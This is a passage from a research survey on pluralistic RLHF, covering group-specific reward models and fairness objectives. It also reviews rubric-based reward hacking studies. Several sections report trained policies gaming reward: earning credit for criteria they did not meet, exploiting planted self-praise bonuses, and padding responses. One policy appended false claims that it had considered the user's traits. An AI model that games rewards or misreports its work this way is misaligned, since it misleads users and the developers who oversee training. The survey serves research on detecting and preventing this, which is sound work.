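Separate reward models prevent one group's comparisons from changing another group's scores. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 60 simulated raters. Twenty preferred concise answers, twenty preferred detailed answers, and twenty preferred technical or formal ones. The method, called Preference-Aware RLHF, clustered the raters by the responses they had chosen and fitted a simple reward model to each of the three clusters.

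Average accuracy rose from 46.9% under pooling to 67.9%, and the gap between the best- and worst-served groups fell from 15.9 points to 9.6. The group that had done best under pooling rose from 56.2% to 63.5% but became the worst-served, while the other two rose from about 41% to 68.8% and 73.1%.

The three groups were the same size, so the experiment doesn't show a majority overpowering minorities. Gopinadh and colleagues use "majority" for the group that the pooled model happened to serve best. The data contained only 971 comparisons on 20 prompts, and a quarter of the raters were held out for testing. That leaves roughly 80 test comparisons per group, so each accuracy has a standard error of about five points. The large gains for two groups are unlikely to be due to chance, but the reduction in the gap could be. The researchers did not train a policy, so they never had to decide how one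 policy should serve three groups.

### The max–min objective

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, propose a rule for that decision, which is to improve the result for whichever group is currently worst off. Write $r_u$ for the reward model of group $u$. The policy then solves

$$\max_\pi \min_u\; \mathbb{E}\big[r_u(x,y)\big] - \tau D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

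At each step, the algorithm finds the group with the lowest average reward and updates the policy to raise it. Group sizes don't appear in the objective, so a group of 2% counts as much as one of 98%.

In the college chatbot example without the KL penalty, a policy that mentions the Pell Grant in a share $m$ of its responses gives low-income students an average utility of $10m$ and high-income students $1-m$. The lower of the two is highest when they are equal, at $m = 1/11$, where each group averages about 0.91. A policy that never mentions the grant gives low-income students an average utility of 0.

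Max–min helps the low-income students less than one might expect. Mentioning the grant every time would give the highest average utility, but max–min mentions it in only 9% of responses, because that is enough to make these students as well off as the others. If the information were worth only 2 to them, the chatbot would mention it a third of the time, because max–min gives a group more suitable responses when it gains less from each one.

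The result also depends on how we compare rewards between groups. Adding 5 to every score in the low-income students' reward model wouldn't change the choices it predicts. But their average reward would then always be higher than the other students', so a model trained with max–min would no longer mention the grant. A developer has to put the reward models on a common scale, which preference comparisons alone don't provide.

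Max–min works best when one response can satisfy several groups. In Chakraborty and colleagues' first experiment, 80% of simulated annotators wanted positive film reviews and 20% wanted short ones. A policy trained on a single reward wrote positive reviews that were too long for the minority, while the max–min policy wrote reviews that were both positive and short. A single essay would not suit both students in the pineapple-on-pizza example as well.

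The larger experiment used GPT-4 to simulate users with opposing preferences. An algorithm sorted users into groups by repeatedly assigning each user to the reward model that best predicted their choices, then refitting the models. It recovered the right groups after four rounds. The table shows each policy's win rate against the starting model, Tulu 2 7B, for one pair of groups.

| Training | Reward accuracy, larger group | Reward accuracy, smaller group | Policy win rate, larger group | Policy win rate, smaller group |
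|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single reward, 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% | 56.0% | 52.0% |
| Single reward, 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% | 57.8% | 44.0% |
| Single reward, 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% | 54.8% | 48.0% |
| Single reward, 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% | 55.1% | 45.1% |
| Max–min | – | – | 57.5% | 60.0% |

The single reward model failed the smaller group once the ratio reached 2:1. The resulting policies also lost to the starting model on that group's preferences, so training made the responses worse for them. This is some of the clearest evidence that majority taste carries over from the reward model to the policy.

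The evidence for the remedy is less clear. The max–min policy was trained on equal numbers of users from each group, so the fair comparison is with a policy trained on a single reward at the same 1:1 ratio. In that comparison, the smaller group's win rate was 8 points higher with max–min, and the gains on two other pairs of groups were 1 to 3 points. With only 50 test prompts, differences that small could be due to chance.

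### When the minority is very small

In *SharedRep-RLHF*, Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025) tested max–min with uneven data. The objective ignores group size, but each group's reward model still learns from that group's comparisons. If a minority supplies 1% of 10,000 comparisons, its reward model has only 100. Statistical error typically shrinks with the square root of the amount of data, so the error would be about ten times as large as with all 10,000.

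Mukherjee and colleagues' remedy, SharedRep-RLHF, assumes that groups share some values. It represents each group's reward as a different mixture of the same underlying traits. The model learns the traits from everyone's comparisons and each group's mixture from that group's own comparisons. The researchers prove an error bound for every group that depends on the total amount of data. As stated, the bound is too strong, because the model can't determine the mixture for a group that supplied no comparisons. The basic idea is still plausible when groups share important values and the minority supplies at least some data.

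Policies were trained on two tasks with known group labels. For film reviews, the majority wanted short text and the minority wanted text that was both positive and short. For school maths problems, both groups valued correct answers, but the majority preferred brief solutions and the minority preferred detailed, step-by-step ones. The minority's average score reached 0.808 for reviews and 0.415 for maths when a max–min policy learned from the true rewards.

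| Minority share | Reviews, MaxMin | Reviews, SharedRep | Maths, MaxMin | Maths, SharedRep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.239 | 0.310 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 | 0.137 | 0.288 |
| 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.194 | 0.293 |
| 15% | – | – | 0.317 | 0.277 |
| 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.296 | 0.270 |

Sharing traits helped most when the minority was small, and when the minority supplied only 1% of the data, it also improved the majority's scores on both tasks. In maths, however, separate reward models worked better for the minority once it supplied 15% or more of the data, probably because a group with enough comparisons of its own gains little from other people's and can lose some of what makes it distinctive. The maths scores don't rise steadily with the minority's share, so it is uncertain exactly when separate models become better.

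The groups were synthetic, and the researchers built a shared value into both tasks, which favours SharedRep-RLHF. But the experiment measured the trained policies' outputs, and it shows that a fair objective can't make up for a reward model trained on very little data about the minority's preferences.

Developers could also collect more data from the people whose preferences a model predicts least accurately. *Who Should We Listen to More* (2026) considers training data in which AI simulators replace most human annotators. The simulators predict some people's choices better than others', so the method estimates where a real human label would help most. When it gave priority to a chosen group and to poorly represented people, human labels for 20% of comparisons recovered between 75% and 86% of the benefit of using true labels for all of them. The benefit was measured by how well the trained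 policies predicted people's preferences, which doesn't establish whether those people would like the policies' responses.

### Reward models for individual countries

A separate model can also preserve too much of what makes a group's data unusual, including its annotators' mistakes. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (Oh, Deepak et al., 2026) presents a method meant to guard against this when training reward models for seven countries, including Chile, Israel and South Africa. The method starts from a general reward model and uses comparisons from PRISM.

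Their method first removes most comparisons on which the general model already agrees with the country's annotators. It then gives each remaining comparison the weight

$$W = \min\left(1,\; e^{(r_{\text{gen}}(y_w)-r_{\text{gen}}(y_l))/T}\right)$$

where $r_{\text{gen}}$ is the general model's score, $y_w$ is the response the annotator chose, $y_l$ is the other response, and $T$ controls how quickly the weight falls. With $T = 1$, a comparison gets a weight of 0.61 if the general model scores the chosen response half a point lower, but only 0.05 if it scores it three points lower. The country's model therefore learns mainly from mild disagreements.

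Oh and colleagues tested each model on all of its country's held-out comparisons and on the subset where the annotators disagreed with the general model. They averaged the results over the seven countries.

| Training | All comparisons | Disagreements with the general model |
|---|---|---|
| General reward model | 58.6% | 0%, by definition |
| Fine-tuning on all the country's data | 62.1% | 27.4% |
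| Filtering only | 46.9% | 63.0% |
| Weighting only | 61.1% | 18.2% |
| Filtering and weighting, tuned | 63.4% | 28.7% |

The full method was slightly more accurate overall than ordinary fine-tuning and used only about half the data. But it matched the country's annotators in only 29% of disagreements, hardly more often than ordinary fine-tuning did. With a newer general model, Tülu 3, the tuned method averaged 61.8%, compared with 62.9% for ordinary fine-tuning.

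Oh and colleagues don't regard a low score on disagreements as a failure, arguing that a model that always matched the annotators' choices could pick up errors or extreme views. The result for filtering alone supports this concern. But a strong disagreement can also reflect a real difference in taste. The low-income students' preference for grant information would be an outlier under a reward model trained mostly on wealthier students, and this weighting would suppress it. The method can't separate mistakes from minority tastes because it uses only the size of the disagreement.

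On a separate survey of global opinions, the models' average similarity to a country's answers was 89.7%, compared with 83.0% for the general model. This average covers only four countries, which the researchers chose partly because their method had worked best there on PRISM. All the training data was in English, and a national average can hide minorities within a country, as Oh and colleagues acknowledge.

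### What did each method know about the user?

These experiments used very different information to tell users apart.

| Experiment | Information about the user | Did it train a policy? |
|---|---|---|
| Elle | A demographic description in the prompt | No |
| Ma and colleagues, main results | None | Yes |
| Ma and colleagues, with criteria | The user's written criteria and profile | No |
| Zhao and colleagues | User ID and past choices | No |
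| Gopinadh and colleagues | A cluster inferred from choices | No |
| Chakraborty and colleagues | A cluster inferred from choices, used only for the rewards | Yes |
| Mukherjee and colleagues | A known group label, used only for the rewards | Yes |
| Oh and colleagues | The user's country | No |

Only Ma and colleagues' test with written criteria is directly about stated intent. Its result is consistent with the earlier experiments in which the preferred response reversed with the context. Neither result shows that a trained policy would serve minority users better. The experiments that did train policies with separate rewards gave everyone the same policy, which could be a fairer compromise but couldn't tailor its answers to individual users.

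Results for groups don't necessarily apply to intent, because one person can have several intents. A student might need the nutrition essay for a class on Monday and the business essay for a competition on Friday. A reward model that relied on the student's country, income and cluster would favour the same essay both times, because those wouldn't have changed. A profile of past choices might even make the second request harder to meet, since it would point to nutrition. Stating the purpose would distinguish the two requests, even if the student's tastes were otherwise typical of the majority.

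## How do models game rubric rewards?

A policy can earn more reward from a rubric without writing better responses. This happens when the judge credits a criterion that the response did not meet, or when the judge grades every criterion correctly but the rubric omits something that matters. For example, the rubric for the nutrition student's essay gives 5 points for accurate nutritional facts. A judge might mistakenly award those points to an essay that only calls pineapple wholesome, and a better judge would catch that error. But if an essay earns the points and then fills five very long paragraphs with repetition, a better judge would not lower its score, because no criterion limits the length.

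Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues at Scale AI measured the two failures separately in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026). They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on about 12,500 medical prompts and, in separate runs, on about 19,800 science prompts, each with its own rubric.

### When the judge credits unmet criteria

Each policy learned from a single judge. The weak judge was GPT-4o-mini, an older and cheaper model, and the strong one was GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. A reference panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 also graded the responses but never supplied the reward. Because the judge and the panel used the same rubrics, any gap between their scores comes from the judging alone. On the untrained policy's responses, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of criteria in medicine and 76% in science, while GPT-OSS-120B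 agreed on 92% in both fields.

Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the judge had just started to credit on 300 test prompts. The exploitation rate is the weighted share of these that all three panel members rejected:

$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\sum_k w_k N_k J_k}{\sum_k w_k N_k}$$

Here $N_k$ is 1 if the judge credits criterion $k$ now but did not at the previous checkpoint, and $J_k$ is 1 if the whole panel rejects it. Suppose the judge newly gives an essay 5 points for facts and 3 for structure, and the panel rejects only the points for facts. The exploitation rate is then 5/8, or about 63%.

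| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

With GPT-4o-mini as the weak judge, the medical policy's reward rose throughout training. The panel's score for the same policy rose from 0.25 to about 0.38 by step 250, then slipped to 0.36. On HealthBench, which has its own physician-written rubrics, the policy improved from 21.4% to 29.3% by step 200, then fell to 27.7% by step 450. This was still better than no training, but the policy trained with the strong judge reached 31.6%. Larger policies were no less prone to gaming the reward. At 14 and 32 billion parameters, the exploitation rate also started near 39% and climbed by about 25 points.

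The rise in the exploitation rate is better evidence of hacking than its level, because a judge that made random mistakes would newly credit some unmet criteria at every checkpoint even if the policy never changed. GPT-OSS-120B and the panel members each scored about 80 out of 100 against labels from medical and science experts, on a measure that weights passes and fails equally. Some of the 15–21% may therefore be the panel's errors, although requiring all three members to agree makes this less likely.

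GPT-4o-mini scored about 75 on the same expert labels, only slightly below the others. The labelled responses came from older models that had not been trained to score well with it as the judge. A test on ordinary responses can therefore make a judge look much safer than it will be after hundreds of training steps in which a policy learns to exploit its mistakes.

Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 wrongly credited criteria into three kinds of judging error. The examples in this table are illustrative.

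| Error | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting part of a compound criterion | 36.0% | The criterion asks for a drawback and why it matters, but the essay only mentions sugar. |
| Treating something implied as stated | 34.6% | The criterion asks the essay to name vitamin C, but the essay only mentions a healthy immune system. |
| Matching the topic instead of the exact claim | 29.4% | The criterion asks how much fibre a serving contains, but the essay only praises fibre. |

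GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but the types of error occurred in nearly the same proportions, which barely changed during training. Mahmoud and colleagues conclude that the errors reflect a general difficulty in grading against rubrics. Splitting compound criteria into separate ones would be easy, but by these figures it would address only about a third of the errors.

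Running the panel throughout training is expensive, so the researchers looked for a cheaper sign that a policy has stopped improving. They sampled responses with the rubric in the policy's system prompt, then compared the probability the policy gave each response with and without the rubric. The gap between the two probabilities shrinks as the policy learns to write without the rubric what it would have written with it. In all four main runs, the gap tracked the panel's score, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97. With the weak judge, the gap stopped shrinking around when the panel's score peaked, while the judge's own reward did not indicate that training should stop.

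In the same measurements, an untrained policy with the rubric in its prompt scored 0.75 with the panel in medicine, about twice the best score of a policy trained with the weak judge and not shown the rubric. Users who can state their criteria to the chatbot may therefore gain more by doing so than by relying on a policy that has learned to guess them.

### Planting a known bias

In ordinary training, several of the judge's biases act at once and nobody observes the true quality of a response. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted a single known bias instead. Their environment, CHERRL, computes the reward as

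$$J_{\text{biased}} = J_{\text{clean}} + \alpha\, b$$

where $J_{\text{clean}}$ is an ordinary judge's score, and $b$ is 1 if a second judge finds the planted feature and 0 if not. The main experiments used $\alpha = 0.5$. A response with a clean score of 0.4 that praises itself would then get 0.9 and beat a modest response with a clean score of 0.8. Hacking shows up as a growing gap between the biased and clean scores, along with more of the planted feature in high-scoring responses.

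The four planted biases favoured certain words, phrases of blessing, self-praise and a fixed format. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with each bias on two tasks, instruction following and health advice. The model learned to exploit the bias in six of the eight settings.

| Task and planted bias | Odds ratio | Step when hacking began | Benchmark score after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions, no bias | – | – | 33.3 |
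| Instructions, certain words | 1.09 | 116 | 27.3 |
| Instructions, fixed format | 0.86 | 301 | 27.3 |
| Instructions, self-praise | 0.53 | 478 | 23.7 |
| Health, no bias | – | – | 47.4 |
| Health, blessings | 1.02 | 68 | 43.2 |
| Health, certain words | 0.91 | 91 | 44.4 |
| Health, self-praise | 0.57 | 460 | 36.1 |

The odds ratio measures whether the planted feature was more common in good responses than in bad ones during the first 60 steps. A value of 1 means no association. On both tasks, the policy exploited biases with higher odds ratios sooner. Wang and colleagues suggest that when a feature often accompanies good responses, training reinforces both. Six runs with one small policy are too few to establish a general rule, but the pattern held when they varied $\alpha$ from 0.3 to 1.

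Self-praise took longest to appear on both tasks, so a developer who inspected only the first 400 steps would have missed it. It also did the most damage, lowering the HealthBench score to 36.1, below the untrained model's 42.8, whereas the other two biases left the policy slightly better than before training. How fast a bias spread after the policy discovered it depended partly on how easy the feature was to produce. The fixed format spread slowest, and Qwen3-4B produced it only 66% of the time when asked directly, compared with at least 95% for the other features.

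Wang and colleagues also built an AI agent that looks for hacking in the training logs. It sees prompts, rubrics, responses and total scores, but not the clean scores, and it compares responses from early and late in training. Its estimates of when hacking began were off by an average of 20 steps across the six runs. General coding agents were off by averages of 33 to 70 steps, and two monitors that examined steps in isolation missed the hacking in three runs. Because all six runs contained hacking, the comparison doesn't measure false alarms.

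A fixed bonus for one feature is simpler than the biases of a real judge. The agent only detects hacking, and Wang and colleagues leave remedies to later work.

### Dropping criteria at random

A model gains most from a shortcut when the same criterion rewards it at every training step. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) therefore removes a random share of each rubric's criteria at each step, usually 30% or 50%, and always keeps at least three. All responses in a group are scored on the same remaining criteria, so their rewards stay comparable. The method needs no extra calls to the judge.

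In the nutrition rubric, only one of the four criteria could drop out at a time. If the plain-wording criterion drops out, an essay that uses tiny sentences to win its 2 points gains nothing from them at that step. But if the criterion for nutritional facts drops out, an essay that meets only the other three gets a perfect 7 out of 7. Dropout adds noise to the reward, most of all for responses whose advantage depends on a single criterion. Over many steps, though, each criterion keeps the same relative influence on average, before GRPO rescales the rewards. Yang and colleagues offer this as intuition for why the method works, not as an established mechanism.

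They trained Qwen3 policies on medical and science rubrics, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the policy's responses to separate test prompts. Without dropout, Claude's score for the 8-billion-parameter medical policy peaked at 31.2% around step 240, then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's score climbed to 72%. In science, Claude's score fell 21.5 points from its peak of 67.5%. The table gives Claude's average score late in training, from steps 400 to 600.

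| Policy size and subject | No dropout | 30% dropped | 50% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, medicine | 28.2% | 29.2% | 30.1% |
| 8B, science | 50.4% | 56.8% | 57.4% |
| 4B, medicine | 23.2% | 23.9% | 26.2% |
| 4B, science | 41.6% | 47.0% | 43.7% |
| 1.7B, medicine | 16.3% | 18.0% | 16.3% |
| 1.7B, science | 34.4% | 36.8% | 37.8% |

In science, both dropout rates helped at every model size. The medical gains are less certain, because nearly every figure comes from a single training run. When the researchers repeated the 4B medical run with 50% dropout, its late average was 23.1% instead of 26.2%, no better than training without dropout. Dropping 60% of the criteria, which they tried only with the 8B medical policy, gave a slightly lower score than dropping none.

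Dropout slowed the decline but did not stop it. With half the criteria dropped, the 8B science policy still lost 16.4 points after its peak. Stopping early would have worked better, since the policy trained without dropout had reached 67.5%, about ten points above the best late average with dropout. But a developer has to know when the policy has peaked. Using Claude to detect this costs about 20 times as much as using GPT-4o-mini, though Mahmoud and colleagues' probability gap might do it more cheaply.

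Near-duplicate criteria weaken independent dropout. If three criteria reward the same behaviour and each independently has a 50% chance of dropping out, all three drop out together only 12.5% of the time. A variant called Block Dropout groups criteria with similar wording and drops each group as a unit, which raises this to 50%. Yang and colleagues report that Block Dropout beat independent dropout by 0.8 to 2.8 points. The 2.8-point gain comes from one of two pairs of runs in the 4B medical setting. In the other pair, independent dropout was 1.1 points ahead.

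The experiment also tested a simplified form of POW3R, which gives more weight to criteria on which the current responses differ. It averaged 27.0% on the 8B medical test, below the 28.2% without any intervention. The researchers suspect this weighting concentrates on the criteria the policy is learning to exploit, but a difference of 1.2 points from one run is weak evidence.

Claude and GPT-4o-mini graded the test responses against the same criteria, so the test can reveal a judge's errors but not flaws in the responses that no criterion mentions.

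### When the rubric omits something important

To find omissions, Mahmoud and colleagues used 500 prompts to compare the original medical policy with the one trained with the strong judge. The three panel models preferred the trained policy's responses on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubrics, but preferred the original policy's responses on 78.4% when they judged without them. Their 1-to-7 ratings without the rubrics show where the trained policy got worse.

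| Quality | Original policy | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The average response had nearly tripled in length, from 2,086 characters to 5,778.

The judges evaluated responses without the rubrics, but their prompt listed conciseness as a quality and instructed them to count false claims and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate answer. These standards are sensible for medical advice, but they count heavily against the kind of response the rubrics had encouraged. A patient who wanted every possibility laid out might have disagreed, and no patients or doctors took part in the comparison.

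The reversal was also milder on HealthBench, where the trained policy's overall rating fell only from 4.64 to 4.41. In science, training with the strong judge instead of the weak one reduced the drop in the overall rating from 1.65 points to 0.31.

Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the rubrics mostly reward answers for including content. They had a language model classify 12,956 criteria from 500 of the rubrics. Criteria that ask for something to be included, such as a fact, a safety warning or a type of formatting, carried 90.2% of the weight. Criteria about avoiding errors or unwanted content carried 8.6%, and the rest fit neither category. This imbalance is understandable, since it is far easier for a rubric's author to list the facts a good answer needs than all the ways an answer can mislead or ramble. During training, the weighted share of inclusion criteria that the policy met rose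 from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of avoidance criteria it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%.

The researchers then followed the same prompts through training. Longer responses tended to meet more inclusion criteria (a correlation of 0.53), but length was unrelated to avoidance criteria. Responses that met more inclusion criteria also tended to contain more false claims (a correlation of 0.20), but false claims did not make up a larger share of their content. The extra errors may therefore come mainly from making more claims.

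All of this evidence is correlational. Length, the number of claims and the share of criteria met all rose during the same training runs, so they would be correlated even if the balance of the rubric did not contribute to the decline in quality. As a next step, Mahmoud and colleagues propose training policies on rubrics with different shares of avoidance criteria, which would test the explanation directly.

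### Compensation between criteria

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (September 2026) attributes much of the gaming to adding up the verdicts on individual criteria. Under the nutrition rubric, an essay that misses the critical criterion can still earn 7 of the 12 points, while an essay that meets only that criterion earns 5. Differences in difficulty make this worse, because a policy that often gets nutritional facts wrong can still add a sentence about sugar almost every time, so it can raise its reward most easily by meeting the easy criteria.

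The paper's remedy, ProRubric, has a language model sort each rubric's criteria into two to five groups before training. In medicine, a group might cover ruling out emergencies or deciding where to send the patient. A response earns a group's points only if it meets every criterion in the group. Each group also has a failure clause, which describes something, such as delaying urgent care, that forfeits the group's points whatever else the response contains.

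If the chances of meeting different criteria are independent, the value of improving on criterion $i$ in group $g$ is

$$\frac{\partial\, \mathbb{E}[r]}{\partial p_i} = \frac{W_g}{W} \prod_{j \in g,\; j \neq i} p_j$$

where $p_i$ is the chance of meeting criterion $i$, $W_g$ is the group's total weight and $W$ is the weight of the whole rubric. Suppose the criteria for nutritional facts and for admitting a drawback form a group worth 7 points. Under a weighted sum, becoming 10 percentage points more likely to admit a drawback always adds 0.017 to the expected reward. In the group, it adds 0.012 if the facts are right 20% of the time and 0.053 if they are right 90% of the time. The sentence about sugar therefore pays best in an essay that already has its facts right.

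Grouping can also remove useful distinctions. The original nutrition essay had accurate facts but admitted no drawback, so it would earn none of the 7 grouped points and keep only the 5 for structure and plain wording. It would then tie with the business essay, which it had beaten 10 to 5 under the sum. If GRPO had only these two essays to compare, the policy would learn nothing from them.

To test the idea, the researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics and used DeepSeek-V4-Pro to grade the results. Coverage is the HealthBench score on criteria written for each conversation. Appropriateness uses separate criteria that physicians agreed on, such as whether the response states an emergency referral clearly. The trained policies' scores are averages over three runs.

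| Training reward | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum, critical criteria given triple weight | 32.0 | 25.3 |
| Weighted sum, response limit halved | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Same criteria, grouped | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| One grade for the whole rubric | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| Weighted sum plus one criterion for appropriateness | 33.7 | 34.2 |
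| ProRubric plus the same criterion | 35.3 | 43.1 |

Training on the sum raised coverage, but appropriateness fell by more than half. Grouping the same criteria, with their wording unchanged, recovered about a third of the loss. Halving the response limit made responses 42% shorter but recovered almost none of it. The way a developer combines the verdicts therefore matters. But ProRubric did no better than having the judge read the whole rubric and give one grade, the method that had worked best for Gunjal and colleagues. With an 8-billion-parameter policy, the single grade scored slightly higher, 47.6 to 45.8.

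Omissions from the rubric matter too. Adding one criterion, that the response should answer the question, stay in scope and suit the person asking, helped the weighted sum about as much as grouping did. This criterion is nearly the same as what the physicians' criteria check, so the gain partly comes from training on the test. Still, the results support both explanations, and the policy whose reward addressed both problems had the highest appropriateness of the trained policies in the table.

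Training with ProRubric left appropriateness far below the untrained model's 54.1. The reward still adds up the groups, so extra material can raise it, and the average response grew from about 3,000 characters to 9,800. The researchers also edited the untrained model's answers and measured the change in reward on a 100-point scale. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points under the weighted sum and by 2.2 under ProRubric. Adding a needless high-risk test did not lower the reward under the weighted sum, but lowered it by 5.8 points under ProRubric. But deleting the key recommendation lowered the reward by only 2.2 points even under ProRubric, not much more than the change of about one point from a harmless paraphrase.

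In medicine, fine-tuning the same model on example answers released with the rubric data did better than any of these rewards. The fine-tuned model scored 66.3 on appropriateness, with coverage about equal to ProRubric's. But fine-tuning lowered accuracy on GPQA-Diamond by 5 points for the smaller model and 12 for the larger one.

The damage from the weighted sum also varied by subject. On four general criteria, such as addressing the main request first and avoiding repetition, policies trained on the sum lost 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but gained 16.0 in writing. The researchers cannot firmly explain the writing result. In science, criteria often require a specific derivation, so merely naming an item earned no points.

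### Repairing the rubric before training

*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests a rubric for omissions before a policy can exploit them. A language model writes a response that meets every criterion but still fails the task. One judge checks that the response gets full marks, and another, which cannot see the rubric, checks that the defect is real and serious. The model then revises the rubric, and the system keeps the revision only if the flawed response loses marks and a reviewer approves the new criteria. The process stops after seven rounds, or sooner if three in a row produce no accepted revision.

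In one example, the user asks for the capital of France and the rubric checks only that the response names Paris. The attacking response names Paris but says it is in Asia, so the repaired rubric also checks the location.

Yang and colleagues first tested whether rubrics could pick the better of two responses. Across nine test sets, the repaired rubrics averaged 77.1% accuracy, compared with 70.1% for unrepaired ones and 74.0% for the best competing method. Accuracy was lower when the attacker, instead of writing deliberately flawed responses, only described possible defects (71.7%) or wrote responses without trying to make them flawed (72.8%). The repairs mostly sharpened existing criteria, and on one benchmark the average rubric grew only from 4.36 criteria to 4.66.

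They then trained three small policies on rubrics for 2,000 real user requests. RubricArmor gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons. For example, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 was 28.9% before training, 30.2% after training on unrepaired rubrics and 33.6% after training on repaired ones. Without the length adjustment, a competing method was slightly ahead of RubricArmor, so its policy may have gained partly by writing longer responses.

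This evidence about reward hacking is indirect, because the researchers did not compare the training judge's scores with a stronger judge's during training. The policies may have improved because the rubrics were more accurate from the start, even if there was just as much hacking later. The method also takes many model calls per rubric. Because the same underlying model attacks the rubric, confirms the defects and makes the repairs, a defect it can't detect will survive every round.

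RubricArmor also cannot recover an intent that the user left out. The quality judge receives the request, the response and the alleged defect, but no information about an unstated purpose. If the student asks for a pizza essay without mentioning the business competition, the judge has no basis for marking a good nutrition essay as a failure, and the repaired rubric may fit the wrong purpose more closely than before.

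### Are rubrics harder to game than learned scores?

None of these five papers compares a rubric with a conventional learned reward model under equal optimisation. Yang and colleagues point out that quality in the dropout experiments rose and then fell, as Gao and colleagues had found with learned reward models. But the two sets of experiments used different models, tasks and measures of quality, so we can't tell from them which kind of reward can be optimised further before quality falls.

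The closest comparison is in the checklist experiments described earlier, where training with the checklist gave better scores on some benchmarks and training with the Skywork reward model gave better scores on others. Because these scores were measured after training, a low score could mean that the policy gamed the reward or that the reward was inaccurate from the start.

A fair test would start from the same policy and prompts, compare the two rewards at equal KL divergence from the starting model, and have people rate the responses without seeing either reward. Rubrics make hacking easier to trace because their criteria can be inspected separately, unlike a single learned score. Mahmoud and colleagues could identify which criteria the judge had wrongly credited.

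## Does knowing about the user create new ways to game the reward?

A reward model conditioned on a user's profile can check whether a response suits that person, but it can also learn to score responses higher just for mentioning details from the profile. The policy has the same profile, so it can exploit this by repeating a detail, which is much easier than working out what the detail implies for the answer. A pooled reward model can't make this mistake because it doesn't receive the profile.

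### Mentioning the user's traits

Zhu, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Faithful and Controllable Personalization via Critique-Post-Edit Reinforcement Learning*, ran into this problem when they trained Qwen2.5 models to answer questions for users with written profiles. Their first reward model was an ordinary Bradley–Terry model, and the policy learned to end its answers with a short note claiming to have taken the user's traits into account. The note raised the score considerably but hardly improved the answer.

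One user asked for hotel restaurants with a tech atmosphere and light meals during a robotics exhibition in Shanghai. The response addressed the user by name, brought up their Tesla, and compared the restaurant's atmosphere to the precision of the servo motors the user works on. It ended by saying it had fully considered their professional background and dietary preferences.

Zhu and colleagues replaced the single score with a reward model that first writes a critique of the response, with suggestions for improving it. It then gives three scores from −5 to 5, which the researchers combine as

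$$S = 0.35\,S_{\text{help}} + 0.40\,S_{\text{pers}} + 0.25\,S_{\text{nat}}$$

The personalisation score $S_{\text{pers}}$ rewards appropriate use of the profile and penalises irrelevant details. The naturalness score $S_{\text{nat}}$ penalises robotic or wordy phrasing. Suppose a response scores 3 on everything, for a total of 3. With an added note about the user's traits, the reward model wrongly raises personalisation to 4, but the note sounds so mechanical that naturalness drops to 1. The total falls to 2.9. If naturalness had dropped only to 2, the total would have risen to 3.15.

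The policy also uses the critique to revise its response, and training uses both versions. For the 7-billion-parameter policy, the researchers tested the two changes separately, each with six responses per prompt.

| Reward used in training | Win rate against GPT-4o, adjusted for length | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry score | 51.8% | 995 |
| Critique and three scores | 59.5% | 409 |
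| Critique and three scores, with revised responses | 64.1% | 447 |

GPT-4.1 judged these comparisons on 300 questions. To adjust for length, the researchers fitted a logistic model that predicts the judge's choice from the difference between the two models and the difference in length, then set the length effect to zero. In the main results, compared with ordinary reinforcement learning on the Bradley–Terry score, the full method raised the adjusted win rate from 53.1% to 64.1% for the 7B policy and from 65.2% to 76.8% for a 14B policy. GPT-4.1 itself scored 62.5%.

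The adjustment removes the advantage of long answers but not any advantage from mentioning traits, and Zhu and colleagues warn that superficial cues can fool the judge too. However, GPT-4.1 agreed with human experts about as well as the experts agreed with one another, so the answers probably did improve. The researchers don't report how often either policy mentioned traits unnecessarily, so the examples show that the hack occurs but not how much of it the remedy removed.

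It is also unclear which part of the remedy worked. Unlike the old reward model, the new one writes a critique, but its training labels also explicitly penalised forced details and robotic phrasing. A conventional reward model trained on the same three scores might also have resisted the hack. Measuring accuracy on existing responses would not have revealed the problem, since the 14B versions of the two reward models scored similarly on a personalisation benchmark (78.7% and 80.6%).

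### When is agreement sycophantic?

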